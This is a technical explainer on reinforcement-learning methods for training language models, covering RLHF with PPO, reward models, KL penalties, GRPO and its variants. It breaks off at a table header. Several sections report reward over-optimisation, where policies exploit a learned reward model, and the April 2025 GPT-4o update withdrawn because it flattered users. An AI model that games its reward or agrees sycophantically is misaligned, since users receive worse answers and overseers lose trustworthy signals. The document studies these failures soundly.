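HATRPO and HAPPO are the practical versions of this method. Both reuse one batch of data for the whole team and multiply each sample's joint advantage by the probability ratios of the agents that have already updated. If the first agent's action has become 1.2 times as likely, for example, the second agent gives that sample 1.2 times the weight. HATRPO then takes a TRPO step for each agent, and HAPPO takes clipped PPO steps. Like TRPO, both only approximate the version that guarantees improvement, so performance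 can still fall.

The experiments gave mixed support for sequential updates. On three StarCraft II maps, HATRPO and HAPPO reached a 100% win rate, but so did MAPPO, a version of PPO that updates all agents together. In simulated robots with a separate agent for each body part, HATRPO and HAPPO did better than MAPPO, and HATRPO's lead grew with the number of agents. HATRPO also beat HAPPO on almost every task. But MAPPO's agents shared one policy network, while each HATRPO and HAPPO agent had its own, so the comparison with MAPPO doesn't isolate the benefit of updating in sequence.

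Sharing a policy can seriously hurt performance when agents need to play different roles. Kuba and colleagues describe a game that gives a reward only when one particular half of the team chooses 0 and the other half chooses 1, or the reverse. Ten agents that share a policy and have no way to tell themselves apart succeed at most 0.2% of the time. OpenAI Five also used one set of parameters for all five heroes, but each copy of the network received an extra input that identified the hero it controlled.

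The guarantee for sequential updates applies only when all agents receive the same reward, so it doesn't cover competition, in which one side's improvement makes the other side's task harder. OpenAI Five learned by playing 80% of its games against the latest version of its own policy and 20% against older versions.

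## PPO in training language models from human feedback

The helpfulness of an answer can't be calculated the way a simulated robot's speed can, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns the reward. People compare answers, a network called the reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and PPO trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this method to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

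### Text generation as a decision problem

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the policy gives a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The next state is the current state with the new token added, so the only randomness is in the choice of token. An episode ends when the model produces an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit.

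Shen and colleagues point out that this fits the policy-gradient framework exactly. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which the network can compute in one pass. PPO computes a probability ratio and an advantage for each token, and clips each ratio separately.

The reward model scores only complete answers, so a 300-token answer may get a single score at the end. PPO uses the critic and GAE to divide the credit among the tokens, so tokens that raise the predicted score tend to get a positive advantage.

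### From comparisons to a reward model

The standard pipeline has four steps:

1. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning, and a frozen copy of the result usually becomes the reference policy.
2. The model writes several answers to each of many prompts, and people mark which ones they prefer. Each preference pair consists of a preferred answer and a rejected one.
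3. A reward model learns to predict these preferences.
4. PPO trains the policy on new answers, which the reward model scores.

The third step normally uses the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a predicted preference probability of 50%, a lead of 1 point gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected) over the pairs. A pair that the model ranks wrongly by 3 points affects the gradient about 20 times as much as one it ranks correctly by 3 points.

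Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to the score of every answer leaves the predictions unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written answers averaged 0. The formula also puts all answers to a prompt on a single scale, so it gives the same 50% prediction whether everyone finds two answers equally good or people are evenly split over which is better.

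### The penalty and the four networks

In the last step, PPO maximises

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x))]

where x is the prompt, y is an answer written by the policy π, and π_ref is the reference policy. The average of the log term is KL(π ‖ π_ref), so β sets the price of moving away from the reference policy.

PPO needs a reward for each token, so the program divides the penalty among the tokens. Each token's reward includes −β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. The last token's reward also includes the reward model's score.

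Suppose β is 0.1, the score is 1.5 and the answer has three tokens. The tokens have probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 under the policy and 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5 under the reference policy. The rewards are −0.069, 0 and 1.522, for a total of 1.453. The third token gets a small bonus because the policy makes it less likely than the reference policy does. For a given state, though, the penalty averaged over tokens sampled from the policy is never negative. The program computes these rewards once, when the policy generates the answer, and keeps them fixed during the gradient steps on that batch.

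Training requires four networks:

| Network | What it does | Does PPO change it? | Size in InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the answers | Yes | 1.3, 6 or 175 billion parameters |
| Critic | Predicts the reward still to come, after penalties, at each token | Yes | 6 billion |
| Reward model | Scores complete answers | No | 6 billion |
| Reference policy | Supplies the probabilities for the penalty | No | Same as the policy |

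The program stores the old policy's token probabilities when it generates the batch, so the old policy doesn't need a fifth network. The critic is often as large as the policy, which has led to methods that don't use a critic.

### One limit per update, another on total drift

Clipping and the KL penalty both discourage the policy from moving away from an earlier version of itself. Clipping compares the policy with the old policy, which the program replaces after every batch, while the penalty uses the reference policy, which stays the same throughout training.

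Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B. A is flattering, and the reward model overrates it, scoring A at 1 and B at 0. The reference policy gives A only 0.1% of the time. There is no KL penalty, and each update moves the policy as far as it can while keeping both answers' ratios between 0.8 and 1.2.

| Updates so far | Probability of A | KL(old ‖ new), latest update | KL(new ‖ reference) |
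|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.006 | 0.0001 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 0.038 | 0.0006 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.24 | 0.0045 | 1.09 |
| 40 | 0.87 | 0.0045 | 5.59 |

Every ratio stays within the clipping range, and no single update has a KL divergence above 0.02. Even so, after 40 updates the policy has an 87% chance of giving an answer that the reference policy almost never gave.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) trained language models using PPO without a KL penalty. The KL divergence from the initial policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

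In the example, a penalty with β = 0.2 would stop A's probability at about 0.13. At that point, the penalty has reduced A's reward from 1 to 0.03 and raised B's from 0 to 0.03, so neither answer has an advantage. With β = 0.02, the penalty on A could never exceed 0.14, so A would keep most of its advantage in reward and the policy would become almost certain to choose it.

The KL penalty allows more drift from the reference policy when more reward is available. If a policy still scores higher than the reference policy after the penalty is subtracted, its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most its gain in reward-model score divided by β. With a gain of 1, this limit is 5 for β = 0.2 and 50 for β = 0.02.

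An alternative is to choose a target KL divergence and adjust β to reach it. According to Lambert's *Lecture 10*, the first RLHF work on language models did this, changing β by at most 2% at a time. The adaptive penalty in the PPO paper works similarly but measures distance from the old policy. Later RLHF programs mostly use a small fixed β.

### InstructGPT

Many later projects copied the design of InstructGPT, which is now mainly of historical interest. About 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers. The supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts, the reward model used 33,000 and PPO used 31,000. The PPO prompts needed no human labels, because the reward model scored the answers.

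For each prompt in the reward model's training data, a contractor ranked between 4 and 9 answers, which gave 6 to 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs, the reward model overfitted within a single pass because the same answer appeared in several pairs. Keeping all pairs from one prompt in the same batch prevented the overfitting and saved computation.

The reward model correctly predicted about 72% of the choices made by contractors whose choices it had trained on and 70% of those made by other contractors. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the reward model predicted a contractor's choice almost as well as another contractor would have. Every policy was trained using a reward model with 6 billion parameters because training one with 175 billion could be unstable.

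PPO trained each policy on 256,000 answers in batches of 512, with ε = 0.2 and β = 0.02. It made one pass over each batch in eight minibatches, for about 4,000 gradient steps in total. The robot experiments in the PPO paper made ten passes, so clipping probably mattered less here.

Contractors preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT model to those of GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of instructions and good answers. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT models also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but they weren't significantly less biased.

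GPT-3 had no training on human-written answers, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of PPO. A better comparison is with the largest supervised model, which InstructGPT beat 73% of the time. This is good evidence that the reward model and PPO together improved on supervised training alone. It doesn't show that PPO was necessary, because InstructGPT also benefited from the ranking data, which the supervised model never used.

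PPO made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these declines by adding gradients from GPT-3's original training text to the PPO updates, without making the answers less popular with raters. Lambert describes later research in which the amount a model forgot correlated closely with its KL divergence from the original policy. Limiting this divergence can therefore be useful even when the reward is accurate.

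### Over-optimising the reward model

A reward model only approximates what people want. If PPO trains against it for too long, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse, which is called over-optimisation. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An over-optimised policy can score well on new prompts too, but the score no longer measures quality.

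Measuring this with people would require a huge number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used these labels to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies.

For PPO, the gold score followed the curve

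R = d(a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and a and b are constants that they fitted to the results. The score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and is back where it started at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. The curve is only a description of the data, and it probably fails very close to the starting point, where it has an infinite slope.

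The reward model's size and training data both affected the curve. Larger proxy reward models had a smaller *b* but almost the same *a*, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Reward models of every size predicted preferences only slightly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but using four times as many new comparisons did. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from a higher score than one with 1.2 billion, so it improved less, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

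Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, the best of 10 answers was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado, and had a higher proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Single prompts don't follow the average trend closely, and the best of 30,000 was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. This was higher than the sponge's gold score, so the gold model was imperfect too.

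The gold score falls behind the proxy's for two main reasons. Some of the proxy's errors are random noise, so choosing high-scoring answers partly selects for errors that happen to raise the score. Under simple assumptions, this makes the gold score rise less but can't make it fall. The fall probably comes from answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

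### What the KL penalty prevents

Gao and colleagues ran PPO with several sizes of KL penalty, set by β. A larger penalty made the KL divergence level off sooner. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores, but their gold scores were no better. The effect was like stopping training early, which can prevent a collapse in quality if β is well chosen.

Lambert's book states that a higher penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given KL divergence. The measurements by Gao and colleagues don't support this, although they warn that their result may depend heavily on the training settings.

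KL divergence is also a poor measure for comparing different methods. PPO needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, partly because some policy changes increase the divergence without affecting the reward. When Gao and colleagues compared the two methods at equal proxy scores, their gold scores were much more similar, and PPO's peaked higher.

A more direct remedy is to improve the reward model during training. If people compare answers from the latest policy, a new reward model can learn from the kinds of answers that misled the previous one. Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing a total distance d among k reward models would add b·d·log k to the gold score, but they did not test their assumption that a and b stay the same for each reward model. Other researchers have combined several reward models, which reduces over-optimisation but doesn't eliminate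 it.

Overoptimisation also occurs in DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that a curve of the same form fits these methods.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it three days later because the model agreed with almost anything users told it. Lambert reports in *Lecture 9* that one reward signal had overpowered the main ones, even though the training run had looked healthy, offline benchmarks looked good and users in trials preferred the new version. Some expert testers thought it "felt off", but OpenAI had no test for excessive agreement before release.

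The experiments with a gold reward model can't reproduce this kind of failure, because in them the original judgements are right by assumption. If people prefer flattering answers, a perfectly accurate reward model will reward flattery. The GPT-4o case is evidence about learned rewards in general, not PPO.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how far a policy should move for a given amount of preference data. In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution. With a KL budget of K and M comparisons, the average gain over the reference policy is at most

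√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

standard deviations, where p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

Each part of the minimum comes from a separate limit. With a KL budget of K, a policy can do about as well as picking the best of e^K answers, and the best of N draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and provide no information about the rest. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, roughly doubles log M, so the KL budget should only about double.

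To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The best gold score closely followed √log M, even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about equally well. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, but not PPO. PPO uses more KL divergence for the same gain, so their results don't directly give a budget for it.

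The KL penalty toward a reference policy has become less common where a check, such as a unit test, replaces the reward model. Lambert considers rewards from such checks much less prone to over-optimisation. GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two language models from 2026, had no such penalty during reinforcement learning. When Lambert and colleagues trained an agent to work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out of the final version.

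## PPO without a value network: GRPO and its variants

Training a language model with PPO normally requires a critic about as large as the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) needs no critic because it samples several answers to each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO to save memory when training a mathematical model, and it is now widely used for problems whose answers a program can check.

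### Why critics struggle with long answers

A critic needs memory for its parameters and gradients, and extra computation to run and train it on every batch. Its task is also difficult, because the reward usually arrives after the last token but the critic has to predict it at every earlier one. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeek-R1* that this gets harder when models reason at length, because a model may later revise or contradict what it wrote first.

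GAE can worsen the problem. Only the last one-step error includes the actual reward, and with λ = 0.95, that error has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, in the advantage of a token 100 steps earlier. That advantage then depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions. When Guo and colleagues compared the two methods on MATH, a set of competition problems, PPO did much worse than GRPO with λ = 0.95 but nearly as well with λ = 1. At least in that test, most of PPO's disadvantage came from using λ = 0.95, a default that had worked well for simulated robots.

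### Advantages from a group of answers

For each prompt, the old policy writes G answers, which receive rewards r₁ to r_G. Every token in answer i then gets the same advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose four answers to a maths question earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has one of −0.58. The update makes the tokens of the correct answer more likely and the tokens of the wrong answers less likely.

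If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update. This happens often with very hard or very easy questions. With groups of 16 answers, a policy that succeeds 1% of the time gets the whole group wrong 85% of the time, and one that succeeds 95% of the time gets the whole group right 44% of the time.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also magnify a trivial difference. Suppose all four answers are wrong, but one earns a bonus of 0.01 for being short. That answer's advantage is 1.73, the same as if it had been the only correct one. *EFRame* (2025) describes this problem and uses right-or-wrong rewards where possible to avoid it.

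GRPO also takes the KL penalty out of the token rewards and instead subtracts β times the following estimate directly from the objective:

u − log u − 1, where u = π_ref/π for the sampled token

For the three-token answer in the previous section, the estimates are 0.193, 0 and 0.027. They are never negative, whereas PPO's version gave the third token a small bonus. Guo and colleagues suggest that PPO's version may discourage long answers, because it penalises the divergence summed over the whole answer.

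GRPO counts as a form of PPO because PPO's clipped objective works with advantages from any source. Shao and colleagues call GRPO "a variant of" PPO, and Huang, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Towards Better Training Signal*, write it as PPO's objective with one advantage per answer and the same old policy, probability ratios and clipping. Leaving aside the KL penalty, PPO's advantage with λ = 1 is the final reward minus the critic's prediction. A critic that predicted the group's mean reward at every token would therefore give GRPO's advantages, apart from the division by the standard deviation.

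### From DeepSeekMath to DeepSeek-R1

Shao and colleagues at DeepSeek started from a model with 7 billion parameters that had already been trained on worked solutions. They sampled 64 answers to each of about 144,000 questions and scored them with a learned reward model. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH.

The GRPO training runs used only one gradient step per batch, so clipping had no effect and the method amounted to REINFORCE with a group baseline and a KL penalty.

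GRPO made the most common of several sampled answers to a problem more likely to be correct, but did not raise the chance that at least one of them was correct. This suggests that the model became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve but did not learn to solve new ones. The result comes from one small model with answers of at most 1,024 tokens, so it may not hold for longer training.

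Guo and colleagues applied GRPO on a much larger scale to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They started from a pretrained model, skipped supervised fine-tuning and replaced the learned reward model with verifiable rewards, which come from checking the output with a program. The program compared answers to maths problems with the known answers and ran test cases on code. The model was also rewarded for putting its reasoning between set markers.

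Guo and colleagues avoided learned reward models for reasoning because policies tended to exploit them during large-scale training. But checking the final answer doesn't show whether the reasoning was sound, and many tasks, such as creative writing, have no answer to check. They also left out mathematical proofs because their correctness was hard to determine automatically.

Training took 10,400 steps, each using 16 answers to each of 32 questions. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for US school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote over 16 answers. The later DeepSeek-R1 model went through further stages, including reinforcement learning with reward models for helpfulness and safety. Guo and colleagues used these reward models only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training on their rewards for longer risked over-optimising them.

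DeepSeek set loose limits on policy change in the first reinforcement-learning stage of DeepSeek-R1, where the clipping parameter ε was 10. This set the upper limit on the probability ratio at 11 and removed the lower limit, since a ratio can't be negative. DeepSeek reports that a smaller ε cut off the gradients of too many tokens, while a larger one could make training unstable. It also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the KL penalty did not tie the model to its starting point.

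Some attempts to reproduce these results may overstate what reinforcement learning added. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, from a family of models that many of these projects used. Before any reinforcement learning, it averaged 38% on five maths benchmarks when given only the question, but 0% with DeepSeek-R1's prompt format. When training uses such a format, part of the improvement comes from recovering an ability the model already had.

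### The length and standard-deviation biases

Liu and colleagues identified two biases in GRPO's objective. The first comes from averaging over the tokens of each answer before averaging over answers. In the example with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, a wrong answer of 500 tokens gets a weight of −0.58/500 = −0.0012 per token, and one of 5,000 tokens gets a tenth of that. The update therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and favours short correct answers over long ones.

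*RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the same bias. In its experiments, a related method produced longer answers when trained on both correct and incorrect answers than when trained only on correct ones.

Researchers have often taken the growing length of a model's answers during training as a sign of better reasoning, but Liu and colleagues argue that the bias is partly responsible for the growth. It probably isn't the main cause in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, because it should have favoured shorter correct answers. Liu and colleagues found that the model's correct answers to MATH questions were about eight times as long as the base model's, and so were its incorrect ones.

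The second bias comes from dividing by the standard deviation, which raises the relative weight of questions that the policy nearly always gets right or wrong. With 16 answers, the average size of an advantage is 1 if eight are correct and 0.48 if only one is. Without the division, these averages are 0.5 and 0.12. The harder question still counts for less, but the division roughly doubles its relative weight.

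For large groups, the division also changes the objective from the average of the success rate, p, to the average of 2 arcsin(√p), whose slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)). Raising a success rate from 1% to 2% then counts about four times as much as raising one from 50% to 51%.

This may be desirable if the aim is to improve on hard questions. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated 6,000 questions, each with its own one-parameter policy, using starting success rates from a real maths dataset. 17% of GRPO's total gradient came from questions with success rates below 10% or above 90%. After 150 steps, average success on the hardest quarter of questions had reached 99%, higher than in the version without the division. In real training, however, the questions share one network, so progress on one can interfere with progress on another.

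Liu and colleagues call their version without either division Dr. GRPO. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it matched GRPO's accuracy and produced much shorter wrong answers. GRPO's answers kept getting longer even after its reward gains had slowed. Liu and colleagues also found the length bias in all five open-source PPO programs they checked, so it comes from a common programming choice rather than from removing the critic.

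### DAPO

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DAPO*, reached only 30% on AIME 2024 when they applied standard GRPO to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. DeepSeek had reported 47% for the same model. They removed the KL penalty and made four changes:

- They raised the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and left the lower one at 0.8. With the old limit, a token with a probability of 0.01 stops contributing a gradient at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise all the way to 1. The new limit lets the rarer token reach 0.0128. This kept the policy's entropy from collapsing.
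- They discarded groups in which every answer was right or every answer was wrong, and sampled more questions until the batch was full. They call this dynamic sampling.
- They gave every token equal weight in the loss, regardless of the length of its answer.
- They stopped treating every answer cut off by the length limit as an ordinary failure. They first excluded these answers from the loss, then added a penalty that grows gradually from 16,384 to 20,480 tokens.

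| Version | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 30% |
| + excluding cut-off answers | 36% |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50% |

Each row adds one change to the row above, so how much a change appears to help could depend on the order in which the changes were added. AIME has only 30 problems, so gains of one or two points are weak evidence. Dynamic sampling made the biggest difference, but it requires generating more answers per update. Yu and colleagues found that training with it still reached a given accuracy sooner, partly because a few very long answers account for most of the generation time.

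DAPO still divides by the standard deviation. Other variants, such as GSPO and CISPO, mainly change how the algorithm calculates or clips the ratio.

### What a critic can add

GRPO doesn't distinguish the parts of an answer that helped from the parts that didn't. If a solution has nine sound steps, a mistake in the tenth and a wrong result, GRPO makes all ten steps less likely. The sound steps may also appear in correct answers, which make them more likely again, but this takes many samples.

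An accurate critic could locate the mistake. If it predicts a 70% chance of success before each of the first ten steps and 10% after the tenth, the one-step advantage is −0.6 for the tenth step and about zero for the first nine. With λ = 1, the advantage is the final reward (0 here) minus the prediction before each step, so all ten steps get −0.7. The λ = 1 setting that made PPO work much better in DeepSeek's comparison therefore removes much of the reason for having a critic.

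Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, tried to make smaller values of λ work for long answers. They adopted two changes from an earlier method, VC-PPO, and added a third:

- They trained the critic on answers from a fixed policy before starting PPO. Programs often initialise the critic from the reward model, which tends to give unfinished answers low scores.
- They used λ = 1 for the critic's targets, so that it learned from actual rewards, and a smaller λ for the policy's advantages. *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), a survey, explains that the reward signal otherwise fades rapidly towards the start of a long answer and the critic learns little from it.
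- They set the policy's λ to 1 − 1/(αl), where l is the answer's length and α is a constant. The final reward then has roughly the same weight at the first token of a long answer as at the first token of a short one.

VAPO scored 60.4% on AIME 2024, compared with 50% for DAPO and 5% for unmodified PPO, all starting from the same model. This is good evidence that a critic can work with long answers, but it doesn't show that the critic explains the lead over DAPO. VAPO also sampled groups of answers, used DAPO's higher clipping limit and token weighting, and added a loss for imitating correct answers.

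### Critics and groups under matched conditions

*Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) reports a better-controlled comparison. Its method, BPCO, keeps the length-dependent λ and the critic targets based on actual rewards. It also restricts the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards, because an ordinary critic can predict a success rate above 1 or below 0. Finally, BPCO leaves the advantages unscaled. They should shrink towards zero as the policy masters its training questions, and rescaling them in each batch would turn the remaining noise into large updates.

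Qi and colleagues developed BPCO on 1,460 maths problems that a small model could already solve. A sound method should learn these almost perfectly, but with standard PPO the reward rose and then collapsed, even with λ = 1. Training became stable when they replaced ratio clipping with a limit on the absolute change in each token's probability. BPCO therefore differs from standard PPO in its clipping as well as its critic.

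In the main comparison, Dr. GRPO and BPCO had the same limit on policy change and the same number of answers per update. Dr. GRPO sampled 16 answers per question, while BPCO sampled one.

| Starting model | Task | BPCO compared with Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 40,300 maths problems | Better in training and on AIME 2025 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17,000 maths problems | Better on AIME 2025 |
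| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 17,000 maths problems | About the same |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Open-ended prompts graded against a rubric | Faster at first, similar in the end |

Qwen3-30B-A3B stopped improving on AIME within 100 steps when trained with a critic-based method that lacked BPCO's two further changes. The method also lacked some parts of VAPO, but the result suggests that VAPO's treatment of the critic is not enough to make training reliable on other models.

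In some runs, Qi and colleagues also gave the critic the reference answer, which the policy never received. This sped up learning on the larger maths dataset but led to earlier overfitting on the small one, and it didn't help with rubric grading.

BPCO's success may come partly from more varied batches, as well as from better credit for individual tokens. With one answer per question, each of its batches covered 16 times as many questions as Dr. GRPO's. The comparison also leaves out the critic's memory and computation, which GRPO was designed to avoid.

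Huang and colleagues found further support for using one answer per question. Their version of PPO, which clips the product of ratio and advantage instead of the ratio alone, was competitive with GRPO on four maths benchmarks. A critic is therefore most attractive when generating answers takes most of the compute, and GRPO when memory is scarce or researchers have little time to tune a second network.

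## Ratio clipping over large vocabularies and divergence-based alternatives

GRPO and most of its variants drop PPO's critic but keep its clipped probability ratio. The original PPO experiments used simulated robots and Atari games with at most 18 actions, whereas a language model chooses from a vocabulary of around 100,000 tokens, most of them very unlikely at any given point. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* that training should limit how much probability moves rather than how large the ratio is.

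### Rare tokens and common tokens

If an update raises a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100. PPO with ε = 0.2 removes the token's gradient once its probability passes 0.00012, even though the full change would move only 0.0099 of the probability mass. If another token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is about 0.81, just inside the clipping range, so PPO keeps its gradient even though 0.19 of the mass has moved, about 19 times as much as in the first case.

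TRPO's theory limits total variation or KL divergence, not the probability ratio w of each token. Total variation is half the average of |w − 1| over tokens drawn from the old policy. PPO checks |w − 1| for one sampled token at a time, which Qi and colleagues describe as a noisy single-sample estimate. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the variance of this estimate has no upper limit, because it depends on squared changes in probability divided by the old probability, which can be tiny for rare tokens. This matters in practice because 7.8% of tokens in a sample from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base had a probability of 0.01 or less.

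### A bound for answers of limited length

TRPO's improvement bound doesn't cover language models, because its constant contains 1/(1 − γ)² and language-model training normally sets γ to 1. Qi and colleagues derived a replacement for answers of at most T tokens. Their surrogate for the improvement is

L′ = E[R·Σ(wₜ − 1)]

where R is the reward for the whole answer and the average runs over the old policy's answers. The true improvement is at least as large as each of these:

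- L′ − 2·R_max·T(T − 1)·D²
- L′ − 4·R_max·S

D is the largest total variation in any state, S is the average total variation added up over an answer's tokens, and R_max is the largest absolute reward.

The proof splits the change in an answer's probability into one term per token. In each term, the earlier tokens have their old probabilities, the current token's probability changes, and the later tokens have their new probabilities. The surrogate uses old probabilities for the later tokens too, so its error in each term is the change at the current token multiplied by the change in everything after it. These factors are at most 2D and 2(T − t)D for token t, and summing their products gives the bound with D². The total variation of the rest of the answer also can't exceed 1, however long it is, so the second factor is at most 2, which gives the bound with S.

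The bound with D² has the same form as TRPO's, with T in place of 1/(1 − γ) and the largest reward in place of the largest advantage. It is also just as pessimistic. For answers of 1,000 tokens with rewards between 0 and 1, a total variation of 0.1 at one position and zero elsewhere gives a penalty of about 20,000 in the bound with D² and 0.4 in the bound with S. A total variation of 0.002 at every position gives a penalty of about 8 in both bounds, although the reward can change by at most 1. The bounds are a reason to measure change by total variation, but they don't justify the thresholds of 0.15 to 0.2 per token that Qi and colleagues use.

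### Divergence proximal policy optimisation

Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO) replaces PPO's ratio test with a divergence test. It removes a token's gradient if the divergence from the old policy exceeds a threshold δ and the update would push the token's probability further from its old value. As in PPO, a token keeps its gradient if the update would move its probability back towards the old value.

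Calculating the exact total variation would require storing the probability of every token in the vocabulary at every position. DPPO instead uses a binary approximation, which treats all tokens other than the sampled one as a single alternative. The total variation between the two simplified distributions is just

|π_new(token) − π_old(token)|

and the training program already has both numbers. With δ = 0.15, DPPO reverses both of PPO's decisions in the example. The token that rose to 0.01 keeps its gradient, and the one that fell to 0.80 loses it.

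The approximation is never larger than the true total variation, but it can be much smaller. If the sampled token's probability stays the same while two other tokens swap theirs, the approximation is zero. Qi and colleagues also tested a version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens separately, and it performed about as well as the binary one. These 20 tokens held 99.4% of the probability at the start of one run. BPCO, the critic-based method in the previous section, uses a limit of the same kind.

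### When the generation and training engines disagree

Training programs normally use one piece of software to generate answers and another to compute gradients. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lists vLLM and SGLang as typical generation engines and FSDP and Megatron-LM as typical training back ends. Even with identical parameters, the two pieces of software give the same token slightly different probabilities because their code and rounding differ. The data therefore come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained, so even nominally on-policy training, with a single gradient step per batch, is off-policy from the first step.

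The ratio exaggerates this mismatch for rare tokens. If the generation engine gives a token a probability of 0.0002 and the training back end gives it 0.0003, the ratio is 1.5 before any learning. That difference of 0.0001 would put the token outside PPO's clipping range. When Qi and colleagues compared the two engines on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, the ratios for rare tokens varied widely, while the absolute differences were more stable.

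This model is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only some of its parameters. A small numerical difference can therefore send a token through different parts of the network. Rollout routing replay, a common remedy, records the generation engine's routing choices and repeats them in training.

Chen and colleagues ran both engines with 8-bit numbers (FP8) to save computation. After about 100 training steps, an 8-billion-parameter model began producing more and more garbled text. Even with the most precise of three FP8 methods, PPO clipped tokens nearly four times as often as with 16-bit numbers. Late in training, about 70% of the mistaken clipping occurred at the lower limit, mostly in high-entropy answers. This clipping removed gradients that would have made garbled text less likely. Lowering that limit from 0.8 to 0.6 prevented the surge but gave lower rewards than 16-bit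 training.

### The stability test

Qi and colleagues tested stability by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the 1,460 solvable maths problems from the BPCO experiments. Each batch had eight answers to each of 64 problems and was used for four gradient steps.

The test included CISPO, which caps the ratio that weights each token's gradient. *DISPO* (2026) explains that every token still contributes under this method. With the test's cap of 3, a good token with a ratio of 100 gets a weight of 3, whereas PPO would give it no gradient.

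| Method | Limit on policy change | Result |
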